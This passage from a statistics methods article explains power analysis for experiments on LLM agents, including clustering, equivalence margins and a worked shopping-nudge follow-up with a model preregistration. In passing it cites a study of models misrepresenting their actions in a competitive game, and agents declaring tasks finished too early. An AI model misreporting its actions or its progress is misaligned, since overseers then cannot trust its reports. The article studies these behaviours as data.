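effective n = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between consecutive responses. It was close to zero in the median test but at least 0.75 in a tenth of the tests. At 0.75, 50 trials give about as much information as seven independent ones. The correction may be too severe, since a method that resampled blocks of consecutive trials raised 26 of the benchmark's grades on these tests and lowered none.

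Running more trials per session would be the most direct solution. For questions about a model's average behaviour, another option is to combine its ten sessions, which would give 60 trials on the lawfulness preference. The analysis should then treat each session as a cluster.

### A handful of models

Studies that generalise across language models often include only five to twenty models. The usual cluster-robust standard errors, which treat each model as a cluster of possibly correlated observations, tend to be too small with so few clusters. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters and estimates that tests with 11 to 20 models have false positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of the nominal 5%.

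Part of the problem is that a few effects give a poor estimate of how much effects vary. If the researcher calculates one effect per model and those effects are normally distributed, a t-test accounts for this by using a larger critical value. The table compares the t-test with a test that uses 1.96 as its critical value. The last column gives the true effect, in standard errors of the average effect, needed for 80% power with the t-test.

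| Models | False positive rate using 1.96 | Correct critical value | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2.78 | 3.76 |
| 10 | 8% | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 20 | 6% | 2.09 | 2.95 |

The textbook formula requires an effect of only 2.80 standard errors, so it overstates power when there are few models. Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of conventional cluster-robust standard errors, and asks researchers to report the number of clusters.

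For more complicated analyses, researchers often use the wild cluster bootstrap. They fit the statistical model with the treatment effect set to zero and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted values. For each language model, they randomly choose +1 or −1 and multiply all of that language model's residuals by it. They then add the residuals back to the fitted values and recalculate the test statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic tends to be when there is no average effect. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a statistic at least as extreme as the one from the real data.

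With five models, a sign-flip test has only 32 possible patterns of signs. In a two-sided test with one effect per model, at least two of those patterns are always as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. With six models, the minimum is 3.1%.

Halimeh and colleagues' study shows how much a small set of models can differ. Across their six models, high reasoning reduced acceptance of a preselected product from about 92% to 86%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, acceptance fell from 84% to 48%, while its smaller counterpart changed less. The pooled analysis does not let the treatment effect vary randomly across language models, so its narrow interval applies to the six models tested, not to agents in general.

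Correlations across models are also limited by the small number of models. The deception study correlated 17 models' reasoning scores with how much more they misrepresented their actions in the competitive game, and one correlation was 0.57 (p = 0.017). With 17 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.48 to be significant, and the study would have 80% power only if the true correlation were at least about 0.63. A significant estimate from a sample this small is likely to overstate the true correlation.

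### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers calculate power after the study, using the effect they observed as the true effect. This "observed power" provides no information beyond the p-value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.01 always corresponds to an observed power of about 73%, a p-value of 0.05 to about 50%, and a p-value of 0.20 to about 25%.

Observed power is calculated from the effect found in the study, so a non-significant result always has low observed power, whether the true effect is zero or the study was too small. In the inspection game, the comparison between GPT-5 and people had a p-value of 0.123. Its observed power at the 5% level would be 34%, which does not help distinguish those explanations. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows which differences the data can exclude. A power calculation made after the study can still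 be informative if the assumed effect does not come from the results, as in McMillan's study of configuration files.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is another poor substitute for a planned test. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulations of a technology forum with 30 separate month-long periods on Voat, a Reddit-like site. For each measure, it reported whether the 99% confidence intervals overlapped.

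Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between their averages is significant at the 5% level. The simulated forum averaged 37.3 daily active users (36.6 to 38.0), and the real one averaged 32.7 (27.7 to 37.6). These intervals overlap, but the difference of 4.6 has a standard error of about 1.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Overlap also becomes more likely as the data become less precise. The average number of unique users was 610 in the simulation and 591 on Voat, but an equivalence test at the 5% level would pass only with a margin of at least about 73 users, or 12% of the Voat average. Nearly all the uncertainty in this difference comes from variation between the real months, so thousands more simulations would hardly reduce it. Tomašević and colleagues could make a stronger claim by choosing a margin for each measure and testing the difference against it.

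### Do cheap runs amplify power?

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* presents "power amplification" as a practical advantage of replacing people with models. Its theorem concerns a two-sided test with a known standard deviation σ and a true effect Δ greater than zero. With N independent responses and a 5% false positive rate, power is approximately

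Φ(√N × Δ/σ − 1.96)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Power increases with the number of responses, N, through the √N term.

The theorem is correct and useful for planning a test of whether an agent responds. But the model's responses estimate the model's own effect, which may differ from the human one, so it is a mistake to treat 1,000 model responses as a larger version of a study with 100 people.

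The paper has a term for this difference elsewhere. Its "representation bias" is the gap between the average response that the model approaches as its training data grow and the true human average. For a fixed class of models, this gap stays the same however much data the model trains on. Generating more responses does not remove it either. The bias adds a term to the power formula. If B is the difference in bias between the two conditions, the probability of a significant positive result is about

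Φ(√N × (Δ + B)/σ − 1.96)

Suppose the treatment has no effect on people but shifts the model's responses by 0.05 standard deviations. The table shows how often a researcher would find a significant effect with the paper's design, which compares one group with a fixed value.

| Model responses | Chance of a significant effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | ±0.196 |
| 1,000 | 35% | ±0.062 |
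| 10,000 | 99.9% | ±0.020 |

The 99.9% rejection rate in the last row is excellent power for a test of the model, but it is a false positive rate for a test of people. A bias in the other direction could hide a real human effect, and extra runs would not reveal it.

The paper also accounts for prompts that the model mistakes for those of another condition. With two conditions and an error rate of δ in each, the expected effect shrinks to (1 − 2δ) times its original size, so misreading 10% of prompts reduces the effect by 20%. The paper's formula for the adjusted bias mistakenly adds a term that should be subtracted, given how the paper describes the mixed responses.

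The proof that the model recovers human effects covers an idealised case. It assumes that the model's estimate for each condition equals the average of the human responses in its training data, and that these data are representative and include the experimental conditions. The paper excludes new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data, which are often the ones where researchers would most like a substitute for human participants.

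Researchers can measure the bias by collecting human data, but the correction is only as precise as those data. With 100 people in each condition, the estimated human effect has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations. If researchers estimate the bias from that experiment and subtract it from the model's effect, they get the human estimate back. Correcting with data from earlier experiments can add information if the bias is the same in the new experiment.

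The precision floor gives a quick check on any claim that a model matches people. Suppose the outcome is a yes-or-no choice near 50%, the margin is ±2 percentage points, and the human study has 100 people per condition. The human effect then has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the floor is 11.6 points. An independent comparison could not establish a match within two points, even with unlimited model runs. Lowering the floor to two points would take about 3,400 people per condition, and reaching 80% power would take about 10,700 per condition if the two effects were identical.

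With 100 people per condition, a margin of ±0.02 is above the floor only if individual responses have a standard deviation below about 0.086. That is possible when people almost agree on a score between 0 and 1, but not when they split evenly between two options.

### Unfinished sessions and changing models

A plan based on the number of sessions started can overstate how much usable data the study will have. In CogArena, only 167 of 400 sessions passed all the completion checks. If a study designed for 80% power kept the same share of its sessions, its power would fall to about 44%. Even if sessions were lost at random, the researcher would have to start 2.4 times as many sessions as planned to make up for the loss.

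Longer time limits would have helped little, because 191 of the 233 sessions that failed a check ended when the agent declared the task finished too early. A pilot should therefore measure the completion rate in every condition and record why sessions end. Researchers can also display a clear completion message on the experiment's page and instruct the agent not to stop before it appears.

How researchers count the incomplete sessions can change the conclusion. One of the four models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, ranked last with an overall score of 26.4 when all 100 of its sessions counted. It ranked third, with a score of 48.3, when only the 41 sessions with enough data to measure its behaviour counted. Fernandez and colleagues report both averages, but a researcher calculating power has to choose one as the main result and simulate the missing data accordingly.

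Unannounced model updates, which Halimeh and colleagues also warn about, can cause an error that more runs do not reduce. Suppose a researcher runs the control condition one week and the treatment the next, and an update in between raises the agent's probability of choosing a product by three percentage points. With 5,000 independent choices per condition, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the study would find a false effect about 85% of the time.

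Running the conditions in random order over the same period prevents this, because an update then affects both conditions. The update may still change the treatment effect, so the researcher should also compare the effect between early and late runs. Repeating the experiment later, as Lin recommends, is a further check. An open-weight model can make exact repetition easier if the researcher saves the weights and software.

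Providers can also withdraw a model. The deception study tested 18 models in its games, but Claude Sonnet 3 was no longer publicly available when the team ran the reasoning tests, so the correlations cover only 17. Researchers who need several measurements from a model should collect them close together in time.

### A checklist for published power analyses

1. Does the calculation concern a response to the treatment, a difference from people or a match with people?
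2. Where does the assumed effect come from, and how large is it in the outcome's original units?
3. Do the test, number of sides, significance threshold and corrections agree with those in the results?
4. What is one independent observation, and do the conclusions extend beyond the items, prompts and models sampled?
5. Does the calculation include the uncertainty in the human benchmark, and is any equivalence margin above the precision floor?
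6. How close are the agent's choices to 0% or 100%, and can the analysis handle a condition in which they never vary?
7. Could a perfect result reach significance with the number of trials or models in each test?
8. Did the researchers choose the assumed effect without using the study's own results?
9. How many sessions finished in each condition, and how does the analysis treat the others?
10. Do the methods give model versions and dates, and did the conditions run over the same period?

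## A worked example: do shopping agents respond to nudges more than people do?

The shopping experiment that Cherep and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a human benchmark for the same products and cues that the agents saw. It is also simple enough that a reader can plan a follow-up by hand and then check the result with a simulation.

### The published comparison

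The experiment ran on ABxLab, software that intercepts each web page and changes it before the agent receives it. The two products in each pair came from the same category, with customer ratings within 10 percentage points of each other and prices within 50%. Each agent had both product pages open in separate tabs and could take up to ten actions, such as scrolling or switching tabs.

The ten cues, which the paper calls nudges, fell into five categories: expert authority, social proof, scarcity, negative framing and incentives. Averaged over agents, the most effective was "Wirecutter's top pick", which refers to a product-review site. It also seems to account for much of the human effect. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, although it changes the price per item and so is not a nudge in the usual sense. Two cues were negative, one of them a warning that the product could not be returned, and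 the analysis counted both as nudges towards the other product.

The nudge effect was 9.9 points for the thirty human participants. Across the 17 agents, the effect on the same pairs ranged from −4.0 to 37.2 points and was significant for 12 agents.

On the project's website, Cherep and colleagues describe agents as far more susceptible than people. This is true of the average effect of four influences (order, price, rating and nudges), which was about 7 points for people and at least 13 for every agent. But the effect of nudges alone was larger than the human estimate for eight agents and smaller for nine. Six of the eight exceeded the human estimate by at least 14 points. The other two, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, exceeded it by 8.8 and 3.5 points, which could be sampling error in the human data.

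The table shows the nudge effect in percentage points for six of the agents.

| Agent | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

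OpenAI's o3 responded less to the nudge than people did on the original pairs. It nearly always picked the product with the higher rating, so the nudge could rarely change its choice. When ratings and prices were equal, the nudge's effect on o3 was six times as large. People might also respond more when the products are otherwise equal, but nobody tested them on those pairs. The human benchmark therefore applies only to the original pairs, or to new ones chosen by the same rules.

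### What the 9.9 points measure

The published analysis compares the two products within each choice. Its nudge effect is the nudged product's share of choices minus the other product's share, adjusted for price, rating and order. An effect of 9.9 points therefore means people chose the nudged product about 55% of the time and the other about 45%.

The paper describes its effects as changes relative to a baseline, but they can't be increases over the average choice rate without a nudge. That rate is 50% because each product in a pair gets the nudge in turn, so a nudge could raise it by at most 50 points, and GPT-4o's effect is 62.1 points. An effect of 9.9 points therefore doesn't mean that adding a nudge raises the choice rate from 50% to 59.9%.

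Another way to measure the same effect is to track one product in each pair. If people choose that product 50% of the time when the nudge favours its rival, an effect of 9.9 points means they choose it 59.9% of the time when the nudge favours it. The follow-up below uses this version because it has two conditions and needs no conversion.

The paper gives no standard error for the human effect. The effect is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which implies a standard error between 3.8 and 5.1 points, and 4.5 is a reasonable value for planning. That value could be too high, because the p-values are corrected for multiple tests and the uncorrected p-value may be below 1%. It could also be too low, because the analysis clustered the data by nudge text and product category but not by person, although each person made 50 choices.

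About 1,000 of the 1,500 human choices involved a nudge. If these choices were all independent, the standard error would be 100 / √1,000 = 3.2 points. Using a standard error of 4.5 points therefore means assuming about twice the variance that independent choices would give.

### A hypothetical follow-up

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a newer agent responds more strongly to these nudges than people do. The agent's figures in this example are invented.

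The researcher uses 50 product pairs and calls the cheaper product in each pair the target. The nudge favours the target in one condition and the rival in the other. For each pair, the agent completes one run with each of the ten nudges in each condition, for a total of 1,000 runs.

The assumed agent chooses the target 50% of the time when the nudge favours the rival and 70% when it favours the target. Its effect is therefore 20 points, which is 10.1 points more than the human estimate. The 70% is an average over pairs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 50% is the same for every pair, which keeps the arithmetic short.

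An audit of shopping agents suggests that a spread of this size is plausible. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave agents pairs of headphones with equal prices and ratings, and added a best-seller claim to one product in each pair. A Claude Sonnet model chose the product with the claim 71% of the time on average. It chose that product no more than half the time in at least one of the six pairs, but in at least one other it still preferred the product when it cost 26% more than the alternative. Six pairs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

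#### Treating every run as independent

The simplest analysis treats the 500 runs in each condition as independent and the human effect as known to be exactly 9.9. The agent's standard error is then

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0303, or 3.03 points

The difference of 10.1 points is 3.33 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level has power Φ(3.33 − 1.96) = Φ(1.37), or about 91%.

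#### Treating pairs as the unit

To generalise to other product pairs, the researcher needs one effect per pair. The variance of that effect has three parts:

- The true effect varies between pairs, with a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625.
- When the nudge favours the target, run noise contributes (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.0625) / 10 = 0.01475. The subtraction is needed because choices are less random on pairs where the probability is close to 0% or 100%.
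- When the nudge favours the rival, run noise contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025.

The total is 0.10225. With 50 pairs, the standard error is √(0.10225 / 50) = 0.0452, or 4.52 points, and power falls to Φ(10.1 / 4.52 − 1.96) = Φ(0.27), or 61%.

#### Adding the uncertainty in the human effect

The standard error of the difference between the agent and people is

√(4.52² + 4.5²) = 6.38 points

The power to detect the difference is now Φ(10.1 / 6.38 − 1.96) = Φ(−0.38), or 35%, down from an apparent 91%.

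Unlimited runs on the same 50 pairs would reduce the agent's standard error only to 25 / √50 = 3.54 points and raise power to 42%. With unlimited pairs as well, the agent's standard error would fall to zero, but the human standard error of 4.5 points would remain, so power would be Φ(10.1 / 4.5 − 1.96), or 61%. This matches the earlier 61% only because the agent and human standard errors are almost equal.

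#### False positives in the simplest analysis

The simplest analysis also produces too many false positives. Suppose the agent's true effect is 9.9 points, the same as the human estimate. The analysis gives a standard error of 3.13 points, so it rejects the null hypothesis when the agent's estimate is more than 1.96 × 3.13 = 6.1 points from 9.9. But the actual standard error is 4.59 points, so 6.1 points is only 1.34 standard errors, and the false positive rate is 18% instead of the intended 5%.

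That figure assumes 9.9 is the true human effect. If we include the human estimate's sampling error of 4.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 6.43. The test then rejects whenever the difference exceeds only 0.95 standard errors, so the false positive rate is 34%.

#### Checking the figures by simulation

A simulation can draw each pair's probability of choosing the target from a beta distribution with α = 1.65 and β = 0.71, which has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 25 points. For the null hypothesis, α = 1.70 and β = 1.14 give a mean of 59.9% with the same standard deviation. The results should be close to those above, but a t-test on the 50 pair effects will have about 59% power instead of 61% because its critical value is slightly higher.

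#### If the control condition has no nudge

Many researchers would compare the nudge with a page without one. If an agent's choice of the nudged product then rose from 50% to 70%, the effect on the published scale would be 70% minus 30%, or 40 points. The human benchmark for the rise would be half the published 9.9 points, or 4.95, with a standard error of 2.25. With the same variance for the agent, power would be about 85%. A researcher who mistakenly compared the 20-point rise with 9.9 would calculate 35% and might abandon a workable study.

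### A design with 80% power

For 80% power, the standard error of the difference must be 10.1 / 2.80 = 3.61 points, which is a variance of 13.0. With 50 pairs and ten runs per condition, the variance of the agent's estimated effect is already 4.52² = 20.4, so adding more people could not bring the experiment to 80% power.

With 200 pairs, the agent's variance falls to 5.1, so the variance of the human estimate can be at most 7.9. It is currently 4.5² = 20.25, with 30 people. If it is inversely proportional to the number of people, the study needs 30 × 20.25 / 7.9, or about 77 people. The table lists other combinations of pairs and people that give 80% power, all with ten runs per pair in each condition.

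| Product pairs | Agent runs | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | Impossible |
| 100 | 2,000 | 220 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 77 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 58 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 47 |

Going from 100 pairs to 200 reduces the number of people needed by more than 140, while going from 200 to 400 reduces it by only 19 more. The 200-pair design is therefore a good compromise unless new pairs are almost free.

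#### Does the human variance fall in proportion?

Adding people reduces the error from individual choices and from differences between people, but not the error from testing a particular set of products. If people respond strongly to nudges on some product pairs and weakly on others, the product-related error shrinks only when they see more pairs.

Suppose the nudge's effect on people has a standard deviation of 15 points between pairs. With 50 pairs, this variation accounts for 15² / 50 = 4.5 of the human variance of 20.25. The remaining 15.75 comes from people and their individual choices. The number of people needed in the 200-pair design depends on which products they see.

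| Pairs shown to people | People needed |
|---|---|
| The original 50 | 140 |
| 200 new pairs, different from the agent's | 70 |
| The same 200 pairs as the agent | 55 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 across pairs between the effect on people and the effect on the agent, which lowers the variance of the difference by 2 × 0.5 × 25 × 15 / 200 = 1.9. If the effects were uncorrelated, sharing pairs would not reduce the number of people needed, and a negative correlation would make the comparison less precise.

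Sharing pairs would also help the original 1,000-run study if the researcher could get the human choices for each pair. Under the same assumptions, power would rise from 35% to 42%. If the researcher wanted to draw a conclusion only about those 50 pairs, the variation between pairs would no longer count as error, and power would be about 55%.

Dropping the trials without a nudge also gets more information about the nudge effect from each person. In the original study, only about 33 of each person's 50 choices involved a nudge. If all 50 do, 77 people may be slightly more than the study needs.

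### Could the study show a match?

The researcher might instead want to show that the agent responds about as strongly as people do. With the published human data, an equivalence test is informative only if its margin is between 7.4 and 17.3 points. The lower limit is the precision floor, 1.645 × 4.5 = 7.4. The upper limit is 9.9 + 7.4 = 17.3, because a prediction of no effect would pass the test with any wider margin.

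The original 1,000-run design cannot reach 80% power with any of these margins. Even if nudges affected the agent and people equally, the design would need a margin of 2.93 × 6.43 = 18.8 points. Unlimited agent data would reduce the required margin to 2.93 × 4.5 = 13.2 points.

With 200 pairs and 77 people, the standard error is 3.63 points when the true effects are equal, and 80% power requires a margin of 10.6 points. If the new human estimate were again 9.9, the informative range would be 4.6 to 14.5 points. A margin of 11 is inside that range and gives about 83% power.

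Even so, an 11-point margin is loose. An agent that ignored the nudges would differ from people by only 9.9 points, which is within the margin. A claim that the agent responds as people do should therefore also require the agent's effect to be significantly greater than zero. Reducing the margin to 8 points would exclude an agent with no response, but it takes about 275 people.

### Changing the assumptions

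#### The spread between pairs

The standard deviation of 25 points could easily be wrong. If an agent always chose the target on 70% of pairs and never on the rest, the standard deviation would be 46 points. An agent run at a low temperature could come close to that, since it tends to make the same choice each time. Cherep and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for every model that allowed it.

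The table shows how the spread affects the results. The false positive rates are for the simplest analysis, including the uncertainty in the human effect. Both power columns use the correct analysis.

| Standard deviation between pairs | False positive rate | Power, 50 pairs and 30 people | Power, 200 pairs and 77 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 26% | 46% | 89% |
| 10 points | 28% | 44% | 87% |
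| 25 points | 34% | 35% | 80% |
| 40 points | 42% | 26% | 68% |

The simplest analysis has a false positive rate of 26% even when all pairs have the same effect, because it treats the human estimate as exact. A pilot with 20 or 30 pairs would show whether the spread of effects across pairs is closer to 10 points or 40.

#### The human benchmark

The size of the human effect matters even more. Cherep and colleagues cite reviews in which nudges change behaviour by 6 to 9 points on average, but warn that these figures are not directly comparable with their own result. Those effects are rises above a control group. If a nudge raised the choice of either product by the same amount, they would equal 12 to 18 points on the scale used here, and the 1.4-point average from the government trials would equal 2.8.

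This table keeps the agent's true effect at 20 points.

| True human effect | Power, 50 pairs and 30 people | Power, 200 pairs and 77 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 points | 77% | Over 99% |
| 9.9 points | 35% | 80% |
| 12 points | 24% | 60% |
| 18 points | 6% | 9% |

A true human effect of 12 points is well within the uncertainty of the published estimate. If the true effect is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 4.5, the larger design has, on average, about a 70% chance of finding that the agent responds more than people. A researcher who wants a better chance needs more people and pairs than the 80% calculation gives.

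The human standard error is also uncertain. If clustering by person raised it from 4.5 to 6 points, the original design would have 27% power, and the 200-pair design would need about 137 people.

A human benchmark from a different task would not solve the problem. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) uses human behaviour as the baseline for four kinds of nudge, including defaults and suggestions. Its human effects come from another decision task, so they would suit a follow-up that gave agents that same task.

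#### Agents that almost always follow the nudge

Nudges may affect some current agents by far more than 20 points. In the grocery-shop experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, six newer models chose the target about 50% of the time without a nudge and 86% to 98% of the time with one, an effect of 72 to 96 points on the scale used here. The researchers adapted their experiment from one with people, and report that the agents responded more strongly than those people did.

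If an agent's effect on the original pairs were that large, even the 1,000-run design would almost certainly detect the difference between the agent and people. But the choice rate would be close to its maximum, so it would be a poor measure of how strongly the agent responds.

Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem by raising the price of the product with the cue until the agent chooses it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a best-seller claim 100% of the time and one with a sentence about its serial number 99% of the time. But a price increase of about 2% was enough to bring the product with the serial-number sentence down to half, compared with about 13% for the one with the best-seller claim. The audit has no human data, so comparing agents with people would require giving people the same price test.

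Given the serial-number result, GPT-4o may respond partly to the presence of an extra sentence, whatever it says. In the follow-up, adding a neutral sentence to the other product would separate this effect from the effect of the nudge's content. The people in the original study saw no such sentence, so the researcher would have to add it for the new human participants too.

The audit contains 113,472 trials but only six product pairs in each of two categories. Buecheler and colleagues point out that these trials are not independent observations of products, and they calculate their confidence intervals by resampling pairs. This matters because effects can differ between pairs. For GPT-4o, the price premium that offset the best-seller claim was 12.9% overall but ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones.

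### A model preregistration

The text below is for the 200-pair design, in which people and the agent see the same pairs. Sharing pairs may reduce the number of people needed, but the correlation between human and agent effects is unknown, so the planned sample is 77 people. A session without a purchase counts as half a choice for each product, so it favours neither.

> We will test whether agent M (model version V, with the attached prompt, tools and settings) responds more or less strongly than people to ten product-page nudges. We will draw 200 product pairs at random from all pairs in the shop's catalogue that meet the attached rules on price and rating. The cheaper product in each pair is the target. The outcome is whether the agent or person chooses the target, and the effect is the target's share of choices when the nudge favours it minus its share when the nudge favours the other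 product. The agent will complete ten runs per pair in each condition, one with each nudge, or 4,000 runs in total. We will recruit 90 people and expect to keep at least 77 after the attached exclusions. Each person will choose between the products in 50 randomly selected pairs, with a randomly assigned nudge and condition for each pair. We will randomise page order for everyone and run both agent conditions in random order over the same two weeks. The main test is two-sided at the 5% level and compares the agent's effect with the human effect, using standard errors clustered by product pair and by person. It has about 80% power if the true effects are 20 and 9.9 points, the agent's effect has a standard deviation of 25 points between pairs, and the human standard error is 2.8 points. We will claim that the agent matches people to within 11 points only if the 90% confidence interval for the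 difference lies between −11 and 11, the agent's own effect is significantly greater than zero, and a prediction of no effect would fail the same equivalence test. If neither the main test nor the equivalence test is significant, we will call the comparison inconclusive. We will score sessions that end without a purchase as 0.5 and report their number in each condition. We will not add pairs, runs or people after looking at the results. Our conclusions will apply to this model version, these nudges and product pairs selected by these rules. The attached simulation code contains the full analysis, all assumed values and the random seed.
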